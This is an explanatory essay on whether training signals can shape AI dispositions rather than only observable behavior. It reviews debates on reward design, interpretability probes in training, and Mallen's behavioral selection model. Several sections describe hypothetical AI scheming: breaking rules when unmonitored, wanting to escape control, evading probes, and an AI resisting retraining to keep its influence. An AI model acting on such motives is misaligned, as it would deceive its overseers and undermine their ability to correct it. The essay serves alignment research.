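# Is every gradient-based training signal a loss on observables?

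## The objection, its terms and an example with two weights

To train an artificial neural network, engineers run it on an example, grade the result with a number, and adjust the network to improve that number, which is called the training signal. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, some researchers sort training signals into behavioral and dispositional ones. A behavioral signal measures what a model outputs or causes, such as whether an answer matches the answer key, a program passes its tests, or a rater prefers one reply to another. A dispositional signal is also a number, but its designers want it to determine what the model would do in general, or why.

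People have proposed dispositional signals because they worry about behavioral ones. According to *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum essay of March 2026, current methods define what counts as a good output and push the model toward it. This yields good outputs on the training examples but guarantees nothing about the process that produces them. A model that is honest only when somebody checks can earn the same grades as one that is always honest. The proposed signals therefore draw on the numbers computed inside the network, the reasons a model gives, or the weights themselves.

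The objection is that there is no real division between signals on observables and signals on dispositions. Every loss is calculated from something that somebody can compute and write down. A signal based on a model's internal numbers would then be just another grade on a measurement, and no signal would measure a disposition itself. If that is right, research on dispositional signals has little to offer beyond what more and better graded examples would provide.

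### Weights, activations, losses and rewards

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of them. Given an input, the computer works through the formula layer by layer, multiplying and adding, and each intermediate number is called an activation. The final result is the output, which for a language model is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Each input produces its own activations and output from the same weights.

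A loss is a single number that is small when the output is good and large when it is bad. The standard choice for language models is cross-entropy, which the programming primer *Loss Functions* explains. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight alone went up a little. Training subtracts a small multiple of this list from the weights and repeats the step many times. By the chain rule, the gradient calculation passes back through the activations between each weight and the output, even if the loss is a function of outputs only.

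Often there is no correct next token to compare with, so developers use a reward, a number that is larger for better results. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the usual arrangement for chatbots. The model writes a text, and a second network, the reward model, takes that text as input and returns a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded texts more probable. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions or on the state of the world.

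The standard candidate for a dispositional signal uses a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs a score for some property, such as whether the model is lying. Developers can add the score to the loss or subtract it from the reward.

### The objection in premises

With its steps set apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. Gradient-based training changes weights only by way of a gradient, and a gradient needs a number that a computer can calculate.
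2. That number is a function of the model's outputs or of its activations.
3. Outputs and activations are both observable.
4. A disposition is what the model would do across possible inputs, most of which never occur in training, and so it is not observable.
5. Therefore no training signal acts on dispositions as such, and every signal is a loss on observables.

The conclusion does not follow without step 4, which is easy to leave unstated. Step 2 is false as written, because a loss can also be a function of the weights alone. For example, engineers routinely add a penalty on the squares of the weights, and this penalty does not depend on any input. Changing steps 2 and 3 to say "outputs, activations or weights" fixes the problem, since a computer can read a weight at least as easily as an activation.

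A related argument appeared earlier in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has a general method for putting particular inner properties into a system, as opposed to "observable outer ones you can run a loss function over". He also argues that losses and rewards can only direct a system toward shallow functions of its sense data, never toward particular things in the world behind the data. He is criticizing current methods, while the objection applies to any method that uses a gradient. The objection also counts activations as observable, whereas *AGI Ruin* treats observable properties as outer ones, so grading a network's internals does not avoid the problem.

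Some researchers who favor training on internals have granted a good part of this. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes defends one way of doing it but concedes in the comments that no sharp line separates a network with a probe attached from a network with an additional output. A probe maps activations to a number, and so does the last layer of any network. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, published the same year by Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of networks at Google DeepMind, argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for the behavior people want. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behavior but forbid training on internals. A commenter on that essay observed that a reward model with a linear last layer is basically a probe on final activations. The comparison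 is loose, because the reward model is usually a separate network whose last layer takes its own activations as input, rather than those of the model being trained.

None of these concessions amounts to accepting the objection's conclusion. Nanda argues that the difference between grading behavior and grading internals depends on empirical facts that nobody has yet established. One can accept that the two kinds of signal are alike in form and still expect them to have different effects.

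### Three meanings of "observable"

The argument depends heavily on the word "observable", which has at least three meanings. A quantity may be observable in the sense of being *computable*, if someone with the model and a computer could work it out. It may be *recorded in training*, if the training run computed it and used it in the loss. Or it may be *visible as behavior*, if an outsider could notice it in the model's text, its actions or their consequences without examining the model's internals.

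An activation in a middle layer is computable, because the computer must produce it to get the output. In ordinary training it is not recorded in this sense, because the loss depends only on the final output, and it is not visible as behavior. The obstacle to using such activations in a reward is engineering work, and in the comments under Nanda's essay, Nanda and a commenter disagreed about how much it would take. The developers would have to apply a probe while the model generates text, or run each finished text through the model a second time. Nanda expected this to be annoying enough to do in a leading laboratory's software that only a significant gain would justify it, while the commenter estimated a few days' work at most.

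The model's reply to a prompt that nobody has ever typed is computable, because anyone could type the prompt and observe the reply as behavior. But no training run has recorded it.

If "observable" means visible as behavior, step 3 is false, because activations are not visible in that way, and the argument fails there. If it means computable, step 3 is trivially true, but step 4 becomes doubtful. Each piece of a disposition can be computed, one input at a time, but nobody can run through all the inputs (though for some networks mathematicians can compute bounds that hold over whole regions of inputs). The remaining conclusion is that every training signal is a function of quantities a computer can calculate, which is true and which defenders of dispositional signals can accept.

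The objection is strongest when "observable" means recorded in training. A training run uses a finite list of inputs, and the loss depends on the model only through the numbers computed for those inputs and perhaps the weights. *What are some non-purely-sampling ways to do deep RL?*, a forum question about reinforcement learning (training by reward), points out that two reward functions can give equivalent samples throughout training and differ everywhere else, so the samples alone can't determine which one the developers meant.

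However, a loss computed only from recorded quantities can still constrain unrecorded ones, because the same weights produce the outputs on all inputs. When training changes a weight in response to one input, the outputs on other inputs also change, sometimes a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. The argument therefore establishes what goes into the loss but not how far its effects reach, which may differ between signals. Here, "observable" means anything computable from the model during training, "observed behavior" means the outputs on inputs used in training, and "unobserved behavior" means the outputs on all other inputs.

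### Two meanings of "disposition"

Philosophers' standard example of a disposition is fragility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing about an object's actual behavior seems necessary for it to have its dispositions, and that many objects differ in their dispositions only because of what they would do. In this sense, a disposition is a pattern of behavior over all possible circumstances. For a neural network, that pattern is the whole function from inputs to outputs, including inputs that nobody will ever supply.

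People also use "disposition" for whatever inside the object causes the behavior. The glass breaks when struck because of its molecular structure. How the pattern of behavior and its cause are related is an old dispute. Philosophie.ch's *The Identity Theory* presents one answer, that fragility is a property of the object's makeup and that belief would likewise be a state of the brain. Here, "disposition" means the pattern and "internal cause" means what produces it, which keeps the two senses apart without settling the dispute.

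In networks, the internal cause of behavior is unusually accessible. The weights and the fixed architecture together determine the output on every input, and gradient descent changes only the weights. So in a plain sense every training signal, however behavioral, acts on the internal cause and through it on the entire pattern of outputs. A loss that depends only on spelling still alters what the model would do in situations unrelated to spelling. The conclusion that no signal acts on dispositions "as such" can therefore mean only that no signal takes the complete pattern as its input, which is a much weaker claim than that no signal alters dispositions.

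*Should We Be Behaviourist About AIs' Values?* (2025) gives deception as the key case in which judging an AI's values by its behavior is not enough, which would be a reason to train the cause of that behavior in particular. A deceptive AI acts well while it follows some other aim, so the essay argues that researchers must take the system apart and test the pieces. But an AI that would betray its developers at the right opportunity differs from an honest one in its pattern of behavior over all inputs. The two behave the same only on inputs that somebody has tried. Deception is thus a reason to distrust observed behavior and to look inside the system for evidence about behavior nobody has observed, but it gives no reason to believe in a hidden disposition beyond the full pattern of behavior.

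### Measuring the freedom left by training

If the issue is how far a signal constrains unobserved behavior, one would like to measure it. Count the loss from the lowest value that any weights can reach, so that the best model has loss 0. Let Q be a probability distribution over unobserved inputs, and let f_w(x) be the output of the model with weights w on input x. The freedom left by training can then be defined as

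D(ε) = the maximum, over all pairs w and w′ with loss at most ε, of the average of |f_w(x) − f_w′(x)| for x drawn from Q.

D is the most that two models can differ on inputs from Q when both score well enough on the training signal. If D is 0, the signal determines the model's behavior on Q. If D is as large as the outputs allow, the signal does not reduce how much that behavior can vary.

This is close to the prediction diameter, a measure defined in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), except that theirs compares forecasting models on the same data used to compute the loss, while this one averages over unobserved inputs. Even on that same data, *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* found that models with nearly equal loss often produced substantially different forecasts, with some showing a rise where others showed a fall. The comparison covered 19 neural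 forecasting architectures and 11 datasets.

For large networks, D is nearly useless for telling signals apart, because it gives nearly every signal the same value. Albini and colleagues note that a network with enough weights can take arbitrary values at finitely many inputs. Let Q consist of a million test prompts not used in training. A big enough network has one setting of its weights that fits all the training data and answers the million prompts perfectly, and another that fits the training data equally well and gives the worst possible answers, so D is as large as it can be. Adding a penalty on some activations at the training inputs does not help, because the network can satisfy the penalty too and still give either set of answers.

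One might take this as a vindication of the objection. It would be, if training picked its result at random from all the weights with low loss. In fact gradient descent starts from particular weights and moves by small steps, and it ends up in some places far more readily than in others. A second version of the measure takes account of this. Run the training procedure twice, independently, and call the two results w and w′. Then

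S = the average of |f_w(x) − f_w′(x)| over such pairs of runs and over x drawn from Q.

The runs differ only in what the procedure leaves to chance, usually the starting weights and the order of the training examples, which both depend on a number called the random seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides the classic evidence that these differences can have large effects. The researchers trained the same models on the same data with different seeds and got nearly the same accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data. But the runs performed differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to show how a model behaves away from its training data. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. More recently, *Accounting for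 Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added the variation between seeds to a statistical test for comparing medical-imaging models, and calculated how much stronger the evidence must be before one model can count as better than another.

S has its own weaknesses. It requires at least two training runs, and preferably many. It is also a property of the whole training procedure, not of the training signal alone. If all runs start from the same weights, as they do when developers adapt one existing language model several times, the results may agree because of those weights, and we would then wrongly attribute the agreement to the signal.

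### Two weights and one training input

All of this can be seen in a model small enough to work out by hand. Let

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

with both weights between 0 and 1. There is one training input, (1,1), with target 1. There is one unobserved input of interest, (1,0), on which the developers want the output 0. Think of x₂ as the feature that ought to decide the matter, and of x₁ as a feature that happened to accompany it in training.

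**Output loss alone.** The squared error on the training input is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is 0 whenever the two weights add up to 1. On the input (1,0) the output is w₁, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so D is 1, the largest value possible. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecified training to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, and this example is literally such a system, with one equation and two unknowns.

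How much two zero-loss models can differ depends on the input. Each model outputs x₂ + w₁(x₁ − x₂) on the input (x₁, x₂), so two of them can differ by as much as |x₁ − x₂|. They all agree on (½,½), but on (1,0) they can differ by 1, the maximum for inputs between 0 and 1. If Q is uniform over these inputs, D is ⅓.

The spread between runs also depends on the starting weights. The gradient has the same entry for both weights, 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so they always move by the same amount and their difference never changes. A run that starts at w₁ = a and w₂ = b ends with w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2. If a and b are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the outputs of two runs on (1,0) differ by 7/30 on average, or about 0.23. If both start between 0 and 0.02, every run ends with an output between 0.49 and 0.51, and the average difference falls below 0.005. The loss and D are the same in both cases, so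 the smaller spread is due to the starting weights alone. The outputs are now all close to ½, which is not the desired value.

Adding a small penalty on squared weights, λ(w₁² + w₂²) with λ > 0, gives the total loss a single minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ), which is very close to ½. Gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. With λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, w₁ can still lie anywhere between about 0.43 and 0.57, but this interval shrinks to a point as ε goes to 0. The penalty therefore determines the model's behavior on (1,0), but that behavior is wrong.

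In the runs that started at random between 0 and 1, the outputs on (1,0) were scattered but averaged ½, so their average distance from the desired 0 was also ½. The penalty removed the scatter but left the average error unchanged. It also removed the runs that had landed near 0 by chance.

**A penalty on an activation.** The term w₁x₁ is an activation, an intermediate number on the way to the output. Suppose somebody penalizes its square on the training input. There x₁ = 1, so the penalty is w₁², and the loss becomes

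(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁².

This is 0 only at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and the model then gives the wanted output on (1,0).

Suppose the penalty is replaced with a second labelled training input, (1,0), with target 0. Its squared error is (w₁·1 + w₂·0 − 0)², which is also w₁². The two losses are the same function of the weights, so they have the same gradient at every point, and training follows the same path from any start. In this model, a dispositional signal and a behavioral one are the same signal described in two ways, as the objection claims.

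The example also counts against the objection, at least if the objection is that training constrains only what it records. With the activation penalty, everything in the loss came from running the model on (1,1), never on (1,0), yet training still determines the output on (1,0), and that output is correct.

The two signals also require different knowledge. Someone writing the label must think of the input (1,0) and know the right answer for it. Active learning is one way to search for such inputs. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), the learner requests labels where models of nearly equal loss disagree, as they do at (1,0). The penalty requires no new input, but its writer must know that w₁x₁ should be zero and that no other part of the network has the same effect.

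**A second path.** That last condition is the fragile one. Give the model another route from x₁ to the output:

f = w₁x₁ + v₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

with v₁ also between 0 and 1, and leave the penalty on w₁x₁ as it was. Training can still bring the loss to 0 by setting w₁ = 0, but now it is enough that v₁ + w₂ = 1. On (1,0) the output is v₁, which can be anything from 0 to 1. D is back at 1.

Gradient descent makes real use of this freedom. Let training start at w₁ = ½, v₁ = 0, w₂ = ½. The model fits the training input and outputs ½ on (1,0). The penalty drives w₁ down to 0. The output on (1,1) would fall as a result, so v₁ and w₂ rise to make up for it, and they rise equally, because their gradients are equal. Training ends at v₁ = ¼ and w₂ = ¾. The output on (1,0) has dropped from ½ to ¼, so half of the unwanted influence is gone and the other half has moved to the path outside the penalty. The labelled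 input (1,0) would not have allowed this. Its squared error is now (w₁ + v₁)², which covers both routes, so the penalty and the label are no longer the same signal. (The label has its own limit. In a large network it would fix the output on (1,0) and could leave the outputs on neighboring inputs open.)

The second path also shows that the disposition is distinct from its internal cause. If training starts instead at w₁ = 0, v₁ = ½, w₂ = ½, the model gives the same output as the previous one on every input, so the two have the same disposition. But the penalty is already 0 and the model already fits the training input, so the weights don't change and the output on (1,0) stays at ½. The same further training has changed one of two behaviorally identical models and not the other. A loss on outputs would have started with the same value for both models, whereas the loss on activations started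 with different values, for reasons unrelated to which model was better.

The example shows most clearly that tightness and correctness are separate. A signal is tight if it leaves little freedom on Q, and correct if the resulting outputs on Q are close to the wanted ones. The penalty on squared weights was tight but incorrect. The output loss alone was loose, though some of its runs gave the right outputs by luck. Neither D nor S is defined in terms of the wanted output, so neither can reveal an error that all the models share.

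D'Amour and colleagues draw a related distinction between failures that vary from run to run and structural failures, which one would expect identically trained models to share. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, in which case a model would have to use the ink to get the best possible score on that data. If the network were retrained with a hundred different seeds, the hundred models could agree almost perfectly and still all misdiagnose a malignant lesion that nobody had marked.

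## Rewards that read actions and rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes argues against behaviorist rewards, which depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. He predicts that they would cause an error like the one the surgical ink caused, and that every training run would share it. He named them after behaviorism, the school of psychology that, in what he admits is a caricature, rejected all talk of thoughts and feelings. Both main traditions of reinforcement learning use such rewards. Programs that play Atari games or Go get reward for an outcome, such as a high score, and chatbots get theirs from a reward model.

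In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that all such rewards eventually produce an AI that schemes, meaning it acts cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do great harm. An AI that never finds a chance, and so always behaves well, still counts as a schemer. His claim is therefore about a disposition and concerns unobserved behavior. The claim is mainly about a hypothetical AI that learns and plans by methods like the brain's, but he thinks it would extend to language models if reinforcement learning came to supply most of their competence.

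### Misdeeds and getting caught

Byrnes argues that an AI can learn to follow rules only if it sometimes breaks one and loses reward for it. But no monitor notices every violation, especially in borderline cases, and the AI keeps whatever reward an unnoticed violation brought. Training therefore always supports the motive "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" but only sometimes supports "follow the rules". Byrnes expects the motive with the exception to win out after many updates.

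Suppose, for example, that a model has 100 chances to break a rule in training, and monitors would notice the violation in 95 of them. Keeping the rule earns 0, an unnoticed violation earns 1, and a noticed one earns −10. A model that always keeps the rule earns 0 in total, while one that breaks it only in the five cases monitors would miss earns 5. If better monitoring leaves only one such case, the second model still earns 1. With perfect monitoring, the second model never breaks the rule in training, so both models behave the same way and earn 0.

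Byrnes argues that even if training favors the simpler rule, that preference could at most break a tie, and there is no tie once some violations have been rewarded. He also doesn't think the exception would be hard to learn, since game-playing programs can already learn rules like "touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad, except when they turn blue".

Developers could also set up honeypots, fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish the AI for taking them. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doubts that they would change what the AI wants. He imagines a prisoner who tries to escape a few times and is caught and harshly punished each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus outside is about to take the other prisoners to a country that won't extradite them. If punishment had removed the man's desire to escape, he would sit in the empty prison and wait for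 the police, which Byrnes calls absurd. The punishments only taught him which attempts fail, and he still wants to escape.

The example shows that punishment can change a belief without changing a desire. It is weaker evidence about where the desire comes from, since the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. An AI's training also has to create the desire, and in Byrnes's account the unnoticed violations create it.

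### Shah's objections

In the comments, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that monitors don't have to be perfect. AI systems that help with the monitoring only need to be good enough that the AI in training can't systematically exploit them. Shah complained that Byrnes assumed the hostile AI had perfect abilities but the helpful ones had flaws.

The invented numbers support Shah. The exception earned 5 because the model picked out exactly the five unwatched cases. If it can't tell them from the rest, each violation has a 95% chance of a −10 reward, and the average result is −9.45. If monitors notice a violation with probability q, breaking the rule earns (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q on average, which is positive only when q is below 1/11. With these rewards, the exception increases reward only if the model can recognize some group of situations in which monitors notice fewer than one violation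 in eleven. Ruling out every such group is hard, and Shah granted that the bar is high, but monitoring doesn't have to be perfect to meet it.

Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that the AI would love to escape control if it were confident of escaping notice, not that it would ever be confident of this. He compared it to a child who gets a thrill from climbing trees and decides that going to outer space would be wonderful. Keeping the child off a rocket is trivial, but keeping the child from wanting to go would mean making sure the child never got a thrill from being high up.

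This reply shifts the argument from reward to generalization. Arithmetic shows that small unnoticed violations can earn reward, but the claim that they produce a desire for large ones is a prediction about unobserved behavior, which the reward function alone doesn't settle.

Shah also pointed out that training rewards an action only for results within a limited period, which is currently short. Training would therefore favor a grab for power only if it brought reward within that period. Byrnes answered that this limit would not apply to the kind of AI he has in mind, which would make long-term plans as people do. He gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan.

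Byrnes had also argued that AI systems used as monitors would be schemers themselves. Shah replied that developers could start with a human overseer who isn't scheming and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this counterargument and rewrote the passage, though he doubts the plan for other reasons.

### Curiosity and compassion

A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what happens inside the system. Byrnes's example from machine learning is curiosity, a reward for novelty that helped programs win the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In a common version, a program gets reward when its predictions turn out wrong. Two programs can enter the same room and get different rewards if one has already learned what the room contains. Byrnes adds that curiosity makes alignment harder, so a reward isn't safer just because it depends on internals.

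Byrnes is more hopeful about human compassion. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he observes that people feel bad when they see a friend suffer, and also when they only believe that a friend far away is suffering. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity in a learned model of the world. On his account, the part that detects other people keeps working all the time but learns only while hard-wired cues such as faces and voices are present. This is a hypothesis, and one commenter doubted that any such mechanism exists for something as complicated as caring about others' mental states.

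If an artificial reward worked like this, it could penalize the five violations that nobody noticed. The AI's own representation of breaking the rule would trigger the penalty, so the AI would no longer gain from breaking the rule unnoticed.

### Detectors that miss something

That result requires a detector that never fails. A commenter on the 2025 essay asked whether the same argument applies to any imperfect reward on internals. Suppose the detector misses two of the five cases. A model that breaks the rule only in those two earns 2, which is less than 5 but more than 0. "Getting away with it" now means escaping both the detector and the human judges. Byrnes replied that he partly agreed, since his pessimistic argument applies to curiosity, and that he hoped to write more about whether it fails for other internal rewards.

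One possible answer is that an AI has less control over its internals than over its actions. Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) predicts an AI's motives from the behavior that training reinforces. It discusses two alternatives to grading results: process-based supervision, which grades the steps an AI takes, and white-box selection, which measures the computations inside the AI and strengthens or weakens them directly. Mallen places the two on a spectrum because process-based supervision with sufficiently fine-grained feedback may be better understood as white-box selection.

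According to Mallen, how much the AI can fake varies along this spectrum. It can choose its actions with a grader in mind, but it can't deliberately control how its thoughts look at the level of single activations. If the measurements were fine enough, the computations behind each reading would be too simple to fool anyone intelligently. Mallen adds that such methods may still be unreliable enough to fail unintelligently, through ordinary overfitting. The commenter's objection therefore still partly holds, because training can favor whatever the detector misses, even though measuring internals makes it harder for an AI to plan around the detector.

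The boundary between the two kinds of reward is also less firm than Byrnes's definition suggests. A behaviorist reward has the form r(a, s), where a is the visible actions and s is the state of the world. A non-behaviorist reward has the form r(a, s, h), where h is the network's activations. If the reward uses h only through a probe's score, p(h), we can call that score a second output of the network. The reward is then a function of outputs and the state of the world, although no weight has changed and training would go exactly as before.

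When a commenter asked what made something an "interpretability system", Byrnes conceded that no sharp line separates a probe from an extra output. He answered that any system counts if it takes activations as input and returns one or more numbers. It could be a probe, or a team of researchers who pause the model after every step, study its activations for a week and rate them for scheming from 0 to 10.

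If p(h) is high in the five unwatched cases, a reward that includes p(h) can penalize them, whether people call it a probe score or an output. But if p(h) can be called an output, classifying rewards by their inputs depends on where somebody draws the edge of the network.

### The case against training on interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what a network's weights and activations represent. Many safety researchers want to keep its tools out of training, because optimizing against a detector can train a model to hide what the detector measures. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin*, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

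Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turned this into a rule. A model produces an output X by some method M, which researchers can analyze with a technique T. They should train only on X, never on M or T, because they use T to detect when the model is misbehaving.

This rule is largely meant to protect evidence. Once a measurement enters the loss, a good result on it is much weaker evidence about cases where nobody looked. But the same is true of outputs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 essay that reviews the dispute, notes that alignment researcher John Wentworth also objects to training against detectors of bad outputs. People who accept training on X but not on T need another reason to treat them differently.

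An example by Matt MacDermott, recounted in the same essay, shows that a detector's effect depends heavily on how developers use it. Suppose 90% of their training ideas produce a misaligned AI. They have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail, but training can easily produce a model that passes without being aligned. If the developers add a training penalty for failing, the gradient pushes models to pass, and the chance of getting an aligned one stays at about 10%. If they instead discard any model that fails and try another idea, the gradient doesn't act on the test result. Out of 100 attempts, about 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

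Nanda argues for research on training with internals because some things are hard to specify through behavior. For example, developers may want to know whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew that people were watching. Bronson Schoen objected in the comments that the central issue is keeping a detector that isn't used in training. Developers who train on behavior can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behavior disappears, they may only have made the internals harder to interpret. Schoen also feared that laboratories would adopt any useful technique until somebody proved it harmful, which would put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

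Nanda replied that there is more than one way to read a model's internals, so if training spoils simple probes, more complex ones or probes for other concepts may still work. He worries more about developers retraining a probe as the model changes than about them leaving it fixed, because after training against a fixed probe, developers can probably fit a new one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much training against one detector degrades the others, which Nanda considers an open question.

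### Which weights the reward changes

Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument as it applies to language models, and considers straightforward training on their internals "almost definitely a very bad idea". His 2026 essay argues that brains escape the most obvious failure because they store beliefs and desires in different places and update them in different ways. People can expect something without wanting it, or the reverse.

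In his simplified model, a desire is a linear function of beliefs. Let b be the list of activations that represent a plan, and d a list of desire weights. The value of the plan is then

V = d·b,

which means multiplying each entry of b by the matching entry of d and adding up the results. A detector reads b and helps to set the reward r. One simple way to learn from this is to change d so that V moves closer to r. The weights that produce b change only to improve the system's predictions about the world. The reward therefore has no gradient path to the activations that the detector reads, or as Byrnes puts it, "The loop doesn't close." In an ordinary language model it does close, because training on reward changes the same weights that produce those activations.

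This gives Byrnes a distinction that doesn't depend on labels, because calling the detector's score an output doesn't affect whether the reward changes b or only d.

On February 13, 2026, he added a correction. Suppose the belief side already contains two plans for deceiving someone, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. No gradient from the reward would create the undetected plan, but if the AI happens to carry it out, the reward makes it more likely next time. Partial versions of the plan could also earn some reward and lead toward it. Mowshowitz quotes a joke about the same problem by the researcher davidad, in which Frog puts a model's reasoning in a box that blocks gradients and Toad answers, "But there is still selection pressure."

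The separation stops the gradient from reshaping the activations directly, but reward can still favor some existing plans over others. Byrnes still thinks this arrangement is much less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe, since reward can't directly rewrite what the AI has learned about the world. A commenter suggested that compassion might work in people simply because the brain's detector is very robust. Byrnes doubted that it is, since people can understand well how someone else feels even when the connection to their own desires is weak or absent.

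To try this with a language model, developers would have to find weights that control its desires but not its beliefs. Another commenter proposed gradient routing, a technique that limits which weights an update can change. The commenter added that such weights may not exist, and that it is unclear how to create them without making the model less capable.

### Choosing what a model learns from an example

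*Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by Thomas McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes intervening in the updates themselves. Suppose a training text does basic math in the voice of a pirate. An ordinary update makes the model better at math and more inclined to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the update into labeled parts, so developers could keep the math and drop the pirate talk. Just deleting the unwanted part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the style another way, much as the unwanted influence moved to the second path in the two-weight example. McGrath reports that other algorithms do work, and calls their common principle "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients).

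McGrath calls the approach intentional design and places it between two extremes. At one end, developers accept any algorithm that gives the required outputs on the training inputs, and at the other they write the program by hand. The approach is meant to restrict which algorithms training can produce, without adding examples. To address the worry about lost evidence, he suggests training with tools that need few resources and testing with different ones that need more. He concedes that the two sets of tools could share a weakness if they rest on the same assumptions about how networks represent things, and that this solution is still hypothetical.

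An early application concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The reward comes from a hallucination probe that runs on a frozen copy of the model. McGrath reports that this works well over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe can still detect hallucinations in the trained model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents Goodfire's work on using such internal features as rewards.

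In the comments under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, its author ranked four ways of training with a model's internals. The table lists them from least to most promising.

| Arrangement | What the signal depends on | Weights that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient passes through the probe | Activations of the model in training | Those that produce the activations, directly |
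| The probe's score enters the reward | Activations of the model in training | The same weights, by making high-reward texts more probable |
| The probe runs on a frozen copy | Activations of the copy | Those of the model in training, never those of the copy |
| Beliefs and desires are separate | Beliefs of the system in training | Desires only |

The essay defends putting the score in the reward by arguing that reinforcement learning selects among things a model already does. Suppose a good probe flags 16 of 32 sample texts as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 will be honest, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces honesty. This argument is strongest at the start of training, because once detected cheating becomes rare, the cheating that the probe misses makes up a larger share of the cheating that remains.

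The frozen copy fits awkwardly into Byrnes's scheme. Its weights are fixed, so its activations depend only on the text it receives, which the model in training wrote. Even a reward taken entirely from a probe on those activations therefore grades the trained model only on what it writes. By the 2025 definition, this makes the reward behaviorist, like one from an ordinary reward model, and Byrnes's argument about getting away with misdeeds applies to it. By the 2026 standard, it belongs with the better arrangements, because training never changes the weights that produce the activations the probe reads.

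## Motives that produce the same behavior

Byrnes wants rewards to shape an AI's motives as well as its actions. This matters only if different motives can lead to the same actions in training. If those motives lead to different actions on some other input, somebody could in principle find that input and tell them apart. Motives that lead to the same action on every possible input are a harder case, because no test of behavior can separate them.

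### Three ways to earn full reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why training might fail to choose between motives. In this model, which Mallen developed with Buck Shlegeris, an AI contains many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A motive is a pattern that favors actions the AI expects to lead to a particular result. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions would change without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind highly rewarded actions, so the patterns with the most influence after training should be the ones whose actions caused their own strengthening.

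Suppose a coding agent gets one point of reward for each of ten tests its program passes, but one test is wrong, so a correct program fails it. An agent that only wants to write correct programs earns 9 points. Mallen describes three kinds of motive that would lead an agent to earn all 10. A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the deployed AI behaves. A schemer wants something that deployment would help it get, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to be deployed. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model, that together happen to produce full reward in training.

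The schemer, the fitness-seeker and the kludge all submit the same program, but they would probably behave differently after deployment. Mallen expects a schemer to try to gain power and a fitness-seeker to go on doing whatever developers reward. What a kludge does depends on its parts. Developers could tell some of these motives apart earlier, for example by credibly offering high reward for a harmful action. An AI that wants reward would accept, while one that wants to keep its influence would refuse, since accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it. A schemer also won't always earn full reward, because it may risk its deployment for a better plan or mistake a honeypot for a real opportunity.

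When several motives earn the same reward, other influences determine which one a model learns. Mallen uses the term "implicit prior" for every influence other than selection by behavior. It includes the habits a language model acquires by imitating human text and any tendency of training to favor simple or fast computations. Mallen compares this to Bayesian inference, where two hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well keep the relative odds they started with. Many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

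Nobody knows which motives the prior favors. It might favor schemers, because there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. But it might instead favor fitness-seekers, because an AI that wants reward directly doesn't have to work out why reward would serve a long-term goal. A commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of what neural networks tend to learn.

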